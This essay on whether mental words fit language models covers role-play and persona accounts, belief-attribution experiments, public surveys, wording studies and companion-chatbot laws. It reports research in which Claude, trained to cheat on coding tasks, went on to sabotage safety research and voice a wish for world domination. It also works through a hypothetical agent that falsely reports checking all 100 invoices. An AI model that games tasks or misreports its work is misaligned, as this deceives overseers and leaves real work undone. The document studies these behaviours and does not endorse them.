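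One reply to the claim that a chatbot's output means nothing is that its words get their meaning from the people who already use them, just as a computer-generated train timetable means something to passengers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject a version of this reply. Even if they are right, meaningless output can still do harm, since a wrong timetable can make a passenger miss a train.

### Chatbots as role-players

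In *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, calls it harmless to say that a phone "thinks we're in the car park", because nobody takes the phrase seriously enough to reason with the phone. People are more likely to take such words literally when the device talks with them.

Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model computes that "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation, just as it computes that "little star" is likely to follow "Twinkle twinkle". Knowing that "little" tends to follow "twinkle twinkle" isn't knowing a fact about the world, and Shanahan argues that the same is true of knowing that "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation. He allows that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

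Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest that people can keep using words such as "believes" if they apply them to a character the chatbot plays. They compare the chatbot to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on one character. In a game of twenty questions, a person would choose an object and stick to it. The chatbot only generates answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the player regenerates its final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

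They also explain how to distinguish three kinds of false answer by looking at behaviour:

- When a chatbot is making something up, its answers vary widely each time the user regenerates them.
- When it plays an honest character with wrong information, its answers stay much the same. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might consistently name France as champion.
- When it plays a deceiver, its answers may also be stable, but they change with what the listener knows. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on which fact each buyer lacked. Someone who played both buyers could expose it.

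The role-play description can be tested, so "role-play" is more than a polite substitute for "lying". The consequences are still real. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who sends money to a real account will get little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part.

Their paper concerns base models, and they warn that later training may blur the distinction between the performer and the part. Shanahan has also rejected the reading that language models can never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), he explains that the word "belief" fits best when a creature can find something out and change what it does, for example by walking over to see whether a pot is full of water. He thinks the word can be used with less caution as systems gain cameras, web access and the ability to run code. A coding agent that runs a test, finds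 a failure and rewrites the faulty line does something similar inside a computer. By Shanahan's standard, "believes" is therefore less misleading for such an agent than for the chatbots of 2022.

### Attributing beliefs because they predict behaviour

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026).

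The researchers gave various models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 separate outputs per case. In some prompts they asked for a probability, and in others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then estimated a number between 0 and 1 for each case, *z*, to represent how strongly the model "believed" that the answer was yes. If the model's answers reflect a single belief, a *z* inferred from some of them should predict the others.

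For yes-or-no decisions, they used this formula:

> log-odds of answering "yes" = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). *α* and *β* depend on the question but stay the same for every patient. Suppose *α* is 2.2 and *β* is 2 for the question "Should this patient have a test?" The formula predicts that the model will recommend a test 10 percent of the time when *z* is 0.10, half the time when it is 0.25, and 80 percent of the time when it is 0.40.

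For highly capable models, the predictions generally put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

This is good evidence that a strong model's answers to differently worded questions are consistent, at least when there are only two possible answers. But consistency is a low standard for belief, because an ordinary risk calculator that computed one probability and displayed it in 16 formats would meet it. An interpretationist can accept that the calculator has a simple kind of belief, but most customers would expect more from a product said to "understand" their patients.

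Other theories have stricter requirements. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), systems built on language models can have beliefs if a belief is a set of dispositions to think and behave in certain ways. But they may not have beliefs if a belief must play the role it has in a scientific theory of human cognition, because their internal workings are so different from those of humans. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) examines whether a model has robust internal representations of the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

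The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the most generous position, calling ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what ChatGPT's intentions to communicate would consist of. ChatGPT's consistent answers about kidney disease don't provide that explanation.

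### The assistant as a persona

Anthropic's persona account attributes beliefs and goals more readily to the assistant character than to the model. It also predicts that training on a reply will make the assistant more like the sort of person who would give it, so developers should ask what sort of person that is.

For example, Marks and colleagues report that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Cheating on code has no obvious connection to world domination, but a person who cheats at work might be malicious in other ways. When the researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. They compare this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also reports that the traits of human characters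 in third-person training stories could transfer to the assistant, although the stories weren't about it.

Human psychology was useful in these cases because it helped explain an effect that a description of the code alone would have left out. It is less useful for explaining errors such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which some models have made despite being good at mathematics. Marks and colleagues treat these as failures to portray the character well, as when a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water gives a scientist the wrong figure. That is plausible, but the account is hard to refute if humanlike behaviour always counts as evidence for it and any other behaviour is put down to poor portrayal. Researchers could test it more rigorously by predicting which kind of behaviour a new training method will produce before they try it.

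The program also generates text that doesn't come from the character. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with code from a notebook file. This suggests that the helpful assistant appears mainly when the text is formatted as a conversation.

But another experiment found signs that the assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote in the user's part of the dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message about a coin toss. On heads, the user would give the assistant a probability problem, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability, so the effect apparently came from post-training.

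Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character accounts for all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour or the underlying model could have goals of its own. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points to evidence that the assistant has dedicated mechanisms inside the model and is more stable than a passing role. If so, Shanahan's improviser describes a base model better than it describes a finished product such as Claude.

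### Leaving consciousness open

A system could have beliefs in the interpretationist's sense without feeling anything. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues therefore accept some talk of a model's knowledge, beliefs and desires, but recommend more caution about consciousness. Marks and colleagues consider conscious experience in AI plausible but highly uncertain. Shanahan and colleagues were more definite in 2023, writing that there was "no-one at home" in a chatbot that appeared to fear for its survival.

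A chatbot's statements about its feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any, since they largely reflect its training. This is a good reason to leave the question open. Freire and colleagues add that people can refuse to treat emotional wording as proof of experience without ruling out artificial consciousness.

This uncertainty doesn't make a slogan such as "the AI companion who cares" accurate. If caring involves feeling, the seller is stating as fact something nobody knows.

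### Denying similarities because the system is a machine

People can also be too reluctant to see similarities between language models and humans. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways this happens. An evaluator may conclude from a failure that a model lacks an ability, when something else caused the failure. The evaluator may also dismiss a model's successful method because people don't use it.

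A language model's failure to count the letter *r* in "strawberry" correctly is misleading. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of as separate letters. Its mistake is then more like a person's poor eyesight than an inability to count. Rejecting a correct proof because a model found it differently from a mathematician would dismiss a successful method.

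Critics may also compare models with people who never make mistakes, a habit that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Grzankowski and colleagues counter this habit with a mistake that people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake, but nobody concludes from it that people can't understand questions.

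Grzankowski and colleagues also quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a pen-pal. If a lifetime of letters would convince someone that a human correspondent had a mind, Harnad thought it would be arbitrary to deny that a machine had one "just because it was a machine". A better reason for doubt is that developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the letters would resemble a person's even if no mind had produced them. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that explanations of this kind can weaken the case for a mind, but not that they refute it. Children also learn to talk partly by imitation, so learning from human language doesn't by itself rule out a mind.

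In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) warns of a related mistake, concluding from chatbots' humanlike writing that humans think like language models. Similar output doesn't show that models think like humans or that humans think like models. An employer who made this mistake might notice only the emails a clerk produces, overlook the judgement behind them, and so find the clerk easier to replace. Capraro hypothesises that people make this mistake but has no direct evidence of how common it is.

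### "The model decided to lie"

Suppose an agent checks 80 of 100 invoices and records this in its log, but reports to a manager that it checked all 100. The manager complains, "The model decided to lie." Supporters of each position would treat the manager's sentence differently.

| Position | Keep | Change or reject |
|---|---|---|
| Mental words misdescribe text processing | The report doesn't match the log | Reject "decided" and "lie"; write "The vendor's software output a false total" |
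| Text without intentions has no literal meaning | The output misled the manager | Reject "lie", because the software asserted nothing |
| Role-play | "Lie", as part of a performance | Write "The system played a dishonest clerk", if tests support this |
| Belief attribution | Both verbs, if they predict the agent's behaviour | Reject "lie" if nothing suggests that the agent had the right total |
| Persona account | Both verbs, for the character | Replace "the model" with "the assistant" |
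| Consciousness is an open question | Both verbs, if they imply no feelings | Don't add that the agent felt guilty or afraid |

The word "decided" implies more than a false report. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as one that pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. To have decided in this sense, the agent would need something like a representation of the 20 unchecked invoices and a goal that the false report served, such as getting a high rating for finished work.

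The manager could investigate by adapting the tests that Shanahan and colleagues propose. If the agent generates the report 20 times from the same log and the total keeps changing, it is probably making the number up. If the total is always 100, the manager could ask the agent to plan the remaining work. If it plans to check the other 20 invoices, that is evidence that it had access to the correct number. The evidence of deception would be even stronger if the agent reported 80 to an auditor who could see the log and 100 to a manager who couldn't.

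Asking the agent whether it lied would be much less informative, for the same reason that Gemini's reply was weak evidence about its training data. LaCroix and colleagues describe a demanding standard that some researchers use for introspection, under which a model must correctly report something about itself that a stronger model couldn't work out, even with the first model's training data. A confession wouldn't meet this standard if anyone could have written it after reading the log.

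The firm has to deal with the 20 unchecked invoices whatever the test results. *AI Deception* (2023) similarly argues that false beliefs caused by AI can do harm before philosophers agree on whether the system has beliefs of its own. But if the agent repeatedly reports the wrong total only to people who can't check it, "lied" is more useful to the manager than "output a false total", because it implies that the agent is likely to mislead people again when nobody can see the log.

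## What the public believes and whether wording changes it

Many people talk about AI in human terms, and critics often blame the words that companies and journalists use. Surveys can measure people's beliefs, but only experiments that change the wording can show whether the words cause those beliefs. The experiments so far have mostly found small effects or none.

### Metaphors and familiarity

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, between May 2023 and August 2024, but lost four of those months to technical problems. They kept 11,790 metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 types.

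The most common metaphors compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, or to a brain, at 10 percent each. Search engines (9 percent), assistants (8 percent) and robots (8 percent) came next. Only 2 percent of the metaphors compared AI to a friend, 1 percent to a god and 0.5 percent to a thief.

The researchers measured how humanlike each metaphor was with a score that works like HumT but replaces "AI" with "he", "she" or "it". "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is a much more natural sentence than "It is a teacher". They counted metaphors that scored above zero as humanlike, and the share of these rose by 34 percent over the period. A starting share of 30 percent, for example, would have risen to about 40 percent. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those with computers and search engines became rarer.

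This is good evidence that Americans changed how they talk about AI, but weaker evidence that more of them thought it had a mind. A speaker could mean much the same by "AI is like a librarian" and "AI is like a library", but probably only the first would count as humanlike. One participant compared AI to a personal assistant because it gets tasks right most of the time, which is a claim about capability. Another compared it to a genius friend without much emotional capacity.

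The warmth implied by the metaphors also rose 41 percent by the end, while the implied competence fell 8 percent. Both scales run from −1 to 1, so a large percentage can be a small change if the average is near zero. The drop in competence fits poorly with Placani's argument that humanlike language inflates what people think AI can do. People who chose warmer or more humanlike metaphors tended to trust AI more and to be more willing to use it. This doesn't show that a friendly image creates customers, because satisfied customers are also more likely to call a product a friend.

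Chatbots have become much more widely used since then. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29 percent of respondents mentioned chatbots and 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

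Familiarity hasn't made people comfortable with AI. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 69 percent of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 22 percent of those who used language models said they had felt manipulated. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Yam (2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help.

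### How the question changes the answer

Even estimates of use depend on the question. Rainie and Anderson found that 65 percent of adults had used a large language model in the past week, while Pew found that only 49 percent used chatbots at all. Use is unlikely to have grown that much between February and May. More likely, the surveys reached somewhat different people, or participants counted different products.

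The answer options matter too. Elon's participants had to choose between saying that AI undermines people's sense of purpose by replacing them in "most tasks" and saying that it lets them find greater purpose by freeing them from "most routine tasks". Sixty-four percent chose the first. But the statements differ in how much work AI takes over as well as in its effect on people, and neither suited someone who expected AI to take over routine tasks without affecting anyone's purpose.

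Survey results on consciousness vary even more. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that two-thirds of respondents think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. Clara Colombatto, one of the researchers, concluded in a university statement that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

The response scale makes this result less striking. According to Chip Chick's *A New Study Has Found That Most People Believe AI Models Have* (2024), participants chose a number from 1 (certain that ChatGPT was not conscious) to 100 (certain that it was). The remaining third apparently chose 1. If so, the two-thirds would include someone who chose 5, even though that person would probably just say no in everyday conversation.

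Two other surveys used different questions. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to possible minds in AI, surveyed 3,500 Americans, and about a fifth said AI was already sentient, according to BroBible. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults in May 2024 to estimate the probability of subjective experience in AI. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view.

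| Survey | What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo | Confidence that ChatGPT is conscious, from 1 to 100 | About two-thirds attributed some consciousness |
| Sentience Institute | Whether AI is already sentient | About one-fifth said it is |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Probability that AI systems have subjective experience now | Median 5 percent, mean 16 percent |

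These results could all describe the same population. If most people think AI consciousness is very unlikely but possible, and a minority think it is likely, two-thirds will choose a rating above the minimum, a fifth will say yes, and the median probability will be low. The ten-country survey, in which 75 percent rated a chatbot at least somewhat conscious, also differed from the others because participants had just talked to the chatbot.

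Dreksler and colleagues compared two ways of asking when AI might have subjective experience. Some participants gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year, and their median for 2100 was 60 percent. Others named the year by which the probability would reach a certain level, and their median year for 90 percent was 2075. The second group seems far more confident, but its question didn't allow "never" as an answer. When the researchers converted each person's answers into a continuous forecast, the median forecasts from the two versions did not differ significantly.

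The same survey suggests how people might come to believe an AI has a mind without anyone claiming it does. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among the 582 AI researchers who answered the same questions, there was no task that a majority thought required it. To a customer who shares the public's view, advertising a chatbot as a therapist may imply that it has feelings.

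People may also say that ChatGPT is conscious without believing it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that such a statement might express, from deliberate pretence to delusion. Someone might give the answer that seems expected, show loyalty to an online community, or play along as they would with a cartoon character. Others might treat a chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without believing that it is, much as scientists use Newton's mechanics without believing it is strictly true.

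Peters gives Replika's marketing as an example of pretence. The company has advertised an "empathetic friend" while stating on a help page that Replika is not a sentient being. People can also sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious, yet feel guilty about insulting it. A single survey question can't distinguish these attitudes. Researchers would learn more by asking what participants conclude from their answer, such as whether it would be wrong to delete a conversation, and by testing whether contrary evidence changes their minds.

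### Richard Dawkins and "Claudia"

In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his conversations with Claude. The science writer James Gleick quotes them at length in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, and the chatbot replied that it did not know whether it had an inner life, though the conversation had felt engaging. He then gave it the text of a novel he was writing, and found its reply so subtle and intelligent that he responded, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Dawkins knows the philosophical literature on consciousness, so simple ignorance can't explain his reaction.

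Dawkins renamed the chatbot Claudia and began calling it "she". He wrote that he forgot he was talking to a machine, and that he hid any doubts about its consciousness for fear of hurting its feelings.

Gleick calls this the ELIZA effect. He points out that Thomas Nagel's paper on what it is like to be a bat was no doubt in Claude's training text, so Claude's allusion to it is no sign of an inner life. Claude's uncertainty about itself is also weak evidence, because it matches Anthropic's constitution. But Dawkins relied mainly on Claude's reply about his novel. That reply may have shown a real ability to analyse fiction, but inferring a mind from that ability, as he did, requires a separate argument.

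It is hard to tell which of Peters's attitudes Dawkins held. He insisted that Claude was conscious but also mentioned suspicions that it might not be, and wrote that confessing something shameful to Claudia would be "almost exactly" as embarrassing as confessing it to a friend. He may have believed in Claude's consciousness during the conversation and been less sure afterwards. Gleick also has some trouble with mental language. His subtitle warns readers that their chatbot "is lying to you", but lying normally requires intentions, and he doesn't think chatbots have them.

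Dawkins was responding to hours of conversation, not to an advertisement, and he chose the name Claudia himself. This is one case, and people who find chatbots unremarkable rarely publish essays saying so. But it shows that someone can know roughly how a language model works and still treat it as a person, as Weizenbaum's secretary did with ELIZA.

### An experiment with matched articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether humanlike wording changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, none of whom had a computing degree or had taken a course in AI. Participants answered questions about AI, read three articles totalling seven or eight pages, then answered more questions. The researchers analysed responses from the 815 people who got at least seven of nine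 comprehension questions right.

Four groups read explanatory articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. The researchers edited the articles on each subject into a humanlike version and a plain version with the same content. The humanlike version used more verbs associated with people and described the AI as the one acting. In one passage it stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, to check whether one reading session could change views at all.

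The researchers compared how much the groups' answers changed on thirteen outcomes, using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than another. A Bayes factor of 6 for no effect means the results are six times as probable if wording makes no difference as if it has an effect of roughly the size the researchers had specified. They treated values below 3 as inconclusive. The middle column combines both subjects.

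| Outcome | Bayes factor for no effect of wording | Effect of the articles on danger |
|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 6.7 | Evidence of no change |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.4 | Evidence of no change |
| AI system's own responsibility | 7.3 | Inconclusive |
| Humans losing control of AI | 7.1 | Inconclusive |
| AI matching doctors | 4.9 | Inconclusive |
| Preferring AI to a doctor | 6.2 | Inconclusive |
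| AI matching teachers | 1.8 | Inconclusive |
| Preferring AI to a teacher | 5.9 | Inconclusive |
| AI replacing experts | 4.9 | Inconclusive |
| AI replacing human company | 3.8 | Inconclusive |
| The previous six combined | 9.2 | Evidence of no change |
| Whether testing makes AI safe | 8.0 | Less confidence |
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 | More negative |

The evidence favoured no effect of wording on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Among people who read about language models, the humanlike wording may have made AI seem slightly more likely to match human teachers, but one weak result among thirteen could easily be due to chance.

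The articles on danger lowered participants' rating of AI's effect on society by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing by about 0.3. Both ratings rose slightly in all four other groups, so answering the questions a second time doesn't explain the declines.

The subject of an article also seems to have mattered more than its wording. Before reading, the four main groups were about equally worried that people could lose control of AI, with averages near 3.2. Afterwards, the averages were 2.8 to 2.9 for people who had read about language models and 2.4 to 2.5 for those who had read about recommendation systems. All four averages probably fell because the second set of questions described more extreme dangers, such as being unable to turn AI off. Readers of the two subjects differed by about 0.4 points, while the two wordings of the same subject differed by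 only about 0.1 in how much answers changed. One article explained that nobody fully understands how language models work, which is a reason to worry in either wording.

This is strong evidence against a large immediate effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. The researchers expected any effect to be around half a point on a five-point scale. When they assumed effects half that size, the number of outcomes with clear evidence of no effect for language models fell from seven to two.

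They also didn't ask whether AI understands, feels or is conscious. They asked about responsibility, control, jobs, safety and benefits, and readers of the humanlike version could have formed a stronger impression that AI has a mind without answering any of those questions differently. Every participant also had to rank "the AI system itself" among those responsible for harm, so the question presented the system as a possible culprit whatever the articles had said.

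A writing task came closer to measuring that impression. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the humanlike phrases in their descriptions. The results gave weak evidence that the wording of the articles made no difference. The researchers report strong evidence that the articles on danger led people to use more humanlike language, but their Bayes factor of 2.671 is inconclusive by their own standard.

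In the experiment, English-speaking Americans read neutral explanatory texts in a single session. Advertisements are shorter and more emphatic, and people may see them dozens of times. "Stop Hiring Humans" also makes a different claim from "automate your sales emails", so changing an advertisement's wording often changes its content too.

### Wording and trust

Whether people trust a product bears more directly on sales than their opinions about society do. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) had 954 people read short pitches for eight pairs of fictional products, such as two drones or two tools for legal advice. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a humanlike description and the other a plain one. Some participants had to choose the product they would trust more for their own use, some had to choose the one they thought would give better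 results, and some answered both questions in turn.

When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the humanlike description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 percent. That small lead could easily be chance. In the earlier example of two competing firms, a lead that size would give the firm with the persona one extra customer in a hundred, which is very little support for the argument from competition.

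The results differed between some products. With personal assistants, the humanlike description won 56 percent of the choices in each of two rounds, although the second round used another kind of humanlike wording. With drones, the plain description won 57 percent in the first round but had no advantage in the second. Humanlike wording also seemed to help a legal tool called JurisDecide and harm one called Judy. Perhaps a person's name already made Judy seem humanlike enough, but one pair of products is too little evidence to establish that.

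Participants' comments suggest that they cared more about what the product did. Several trusted neither product and chose the less dangerous one, such as software that recommends hobbies instead of software that handles money. Because participants had to pick one, their choices don't show how many would have used either.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments run in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Some versions described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, some as precise and objective, and some as neither. Each version also emphasised either the risks of AI or its progress.

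Among people who read the article about risks, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no description of this kind. The humanlike one raised it by 0.28, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Among people who read the article about progress, the machine-like description had an estimated effect of zero, because the statistical model includes an adjustment of −0.48 for that article. The difference may arise because precision reassures readers who have just learned about dangers, whereas readers who have seen only good news don't need reassurance.

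"Precise" and "objective" also make claims about capability that a plain description wouldn't, and a patient has good reason to value those capabilities. The articles in the American experiment changed the tone but kept the content the same, whereas these descriptions changed the content too. The result suggests that a seller can win trust with machine-like qualities, but a description without either kind of praise might not do as well.

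In the second experiment, 868 people used a chatbot to learn about connections between brains and computers. Some used Kai, which had a human picture and a warm manner, and others used InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and a concise manner. People who used Kai felt a stronger sense of a personal relationship, by 0.54 points, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust, credibility, usefulness or willingness to use the chatbot again.

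The researchers nevertheless report that Kai's humanlike features increased trust indirectly. Kai felt more like a responsive companion, and people who had this feeling tended to trust the chatbot more. They estimate this indirect gain at 0.26 points, but an opposite effect cancelled it out. Only the net effect matters to a company, so on this evidence it would have done just as well with InfoBot. The indirect gain is also uncertain, because the experiment randomly assigned which chatbot people used but not whether it felt like a companion, and people who already trusted AI may have been more open to that feeling.

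Some participants may also have answered carelessly. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical responses throughout more than one block of questions. This would have removed about three-quarters of participants, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the results.

### Why wording might matter so little

If humanlike wording hardly changes what readers think, dropping it would make little difference to sellers or to the critics who want it gone. But people still describe AI in human terms, so either something else must encourage them to, or the wording must have an effect that a single study session can't detect.

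People may form their beliefs about chatbots by using them. A chatbot that answers in the first person and follows a conversation leaves a much more vivid impression than an article does. Dawkins's experience fits this explanation, as does the difference between Kai and InfoBot. The Waterloo researchers also found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to consider it conscious, although this belief could equally lead people to use it more. In the American experiment, 89 percent of participants had already used a chatbot, so they may have learned nothing new from an article that described one as thinking. If this explanation is right, product design and trained manner affect public belief much more than advertising copy does.

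Repeated exposure to humanlike wording might also change beliefs over time, although a few pages add little to years of headlines, films and conversations. The gradual change in Americans' metaphors is consistent with this, as is the finding that managers shifted blame to an "AI employee" only where their organisations already listed agents on a chart. But supporters of this explanation can attribute any negative result to too little exposure, so it is testable only if they say how much should be enough.

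Or people's beliefs may already be set. In the German experiments, a combined measure of participants' attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it predicted trust much better than any description did. This is partly true by definition, since people who like AI will usually say they trust it. But the articles on danger changed views of AI's effect on society within an hour, so at least those views weren't fixed. Beliefs about whether AI has a mind could be harder to change, but the experiment didn't measure them.

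A six-month trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit adults who don't yet use chatbots, who make up about half of Americans by Pew's count. They would randomly give each person a humanlike chatbot, an equally capable plain one, or none. Separately, they would randomly assign each person weekly news and advertisements in either humanlike or plain wording. Each month, participants would answer the same questions about what AI can do, whether it understands or feels anything, and what they would pay for it.

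| Explanation | What the trial should find |
|---|---|
| People learn from using the products | Beliefs differ between people with different chatbots, whatever they read |
| Exposure accumulates | Wording makes no visible difference in the first month but a growing one later |
| Beliefs are already set | Neither the chatbots nor the reading changes much |

If the chatbots changed people's beliefs but reading articles did not, even after six months, people probably treat "thinks" in an article as a figure of speech.

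The trial would need to be large. For a good chance (80 percent) of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

> people needed in each group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Hou and colleagues had about 360 people for each wording, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,600 people in each of the three chatbot groups, or 4,800 in total. Because participants would still see humanlike descriptions of AI outside the trial, it could measure the effect of adding more of them, but not of removing them altogether. One company's advertising can also only add to the descriptions people already see.

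## Laws and court cases on humanlike AI products

A law can make every seller remove a humanlike feature at once, which no company can do in an experiment. If customers keep paying afterwards, the industry didn't need the feature, even if each firm had needed it to keep up with rivals. Few laws do this. Most require sellers to disclose that a product is AI or to protect children, and don't restrict the product's persona. China's 2026 rules come closer to testing whether the industry needs humanlike features, because they led three large companies to remove companion characters from popular chatbots.

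### The rules in Europe, California and China

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | California, SB 243 | China, Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | July 15, 2026 |
| Products covered | AI that interacts directly with people | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction |
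| People protected | Everyone | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors | Everyone, with extra duties for minors and elderly people |
| Humanlike features restricted | None, but people must learn that it is AI | None as such; disclosure if users would be misled | Fostering dependence; emotional manipulation; virtual partners and relatives for minors |
| Left alone | Names, voices, "I", warmth, job titles | The same, and most workplace and customer service bots | Names, voices, "I", and companions for adults within those limits; work assistants |

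The European rule covers the most products but requires little. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists chatbots, AI agents, voice assistants and avatars among the systems covered. According to TrustArc, a provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are dated July 20, less than two weeks before the disclosure duty took effect. The European Commission (2026) gives a later date, December 2, for systems that were already on sale to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

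The duty to disclose AI changes little for ChatGPT, because people who open it already know what it is. It matters more when an agent called Nora emails a supplier about a missing invoice, because the supplier may think Nora is a human clerk. The seller has to correct that impression but can keep the name and job title. Disclosure is most likely to reduce sales when companies use AI to contact people who didn't ask for it, as in the sales calls that Luo and colleagues studied.

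The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot partly by its humanlike features and its ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations. This probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how the company sells it. The law doesn't forbid humanlike features, and an operator must state that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

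An operator that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. For users of any age, the operator needs a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law exempts bots used only for business operations, such as an invoice tool.

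Other American states will soon regulate more directly how chatbots talk. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that laws in Oregon and Washington, effective January 1, 2027, restrict messages to minors that simulate abandonment. Replika's message "You can't ignore me forever!" might well count as simulating abandonment.

China's rules restrict design for adults too. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must not cater to users so much that users become dependent or their real relationships suffer. Providers must not design a service to replace real social interaction, and they can't keep a conversation going when a user asks to leave. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent even for permitted services of this kind, and parents must be able to block particular characters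 and limit spending.

Accounts of the break-reminder requirement differ. Just Security describes a reminder for any user after two hours of continuous use, while Latham & Watkins describes reminders every two hours for users who show signs of dependence.

Where no other law sets a penalty, fines are small, normally at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, has averaged roughly 160,000 yuan a day from Apple purchases alone, so the largest fine would equal little more than a day of those sales. Closure is a greater threat to companies than fines, since regulators can order a provider to stop offering a service. App stores must also check that a service has completed the required safety assessment before listing it.

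### After Chinese chatbots lost their companions

Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on June 30, 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion services in Doubao and Qwen on July 15, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. All three companies kept their general assistants. The rules left providers to judge what counts as continuing emotional interaction, and these companies decided that they had to remove characters made purely for companionship.

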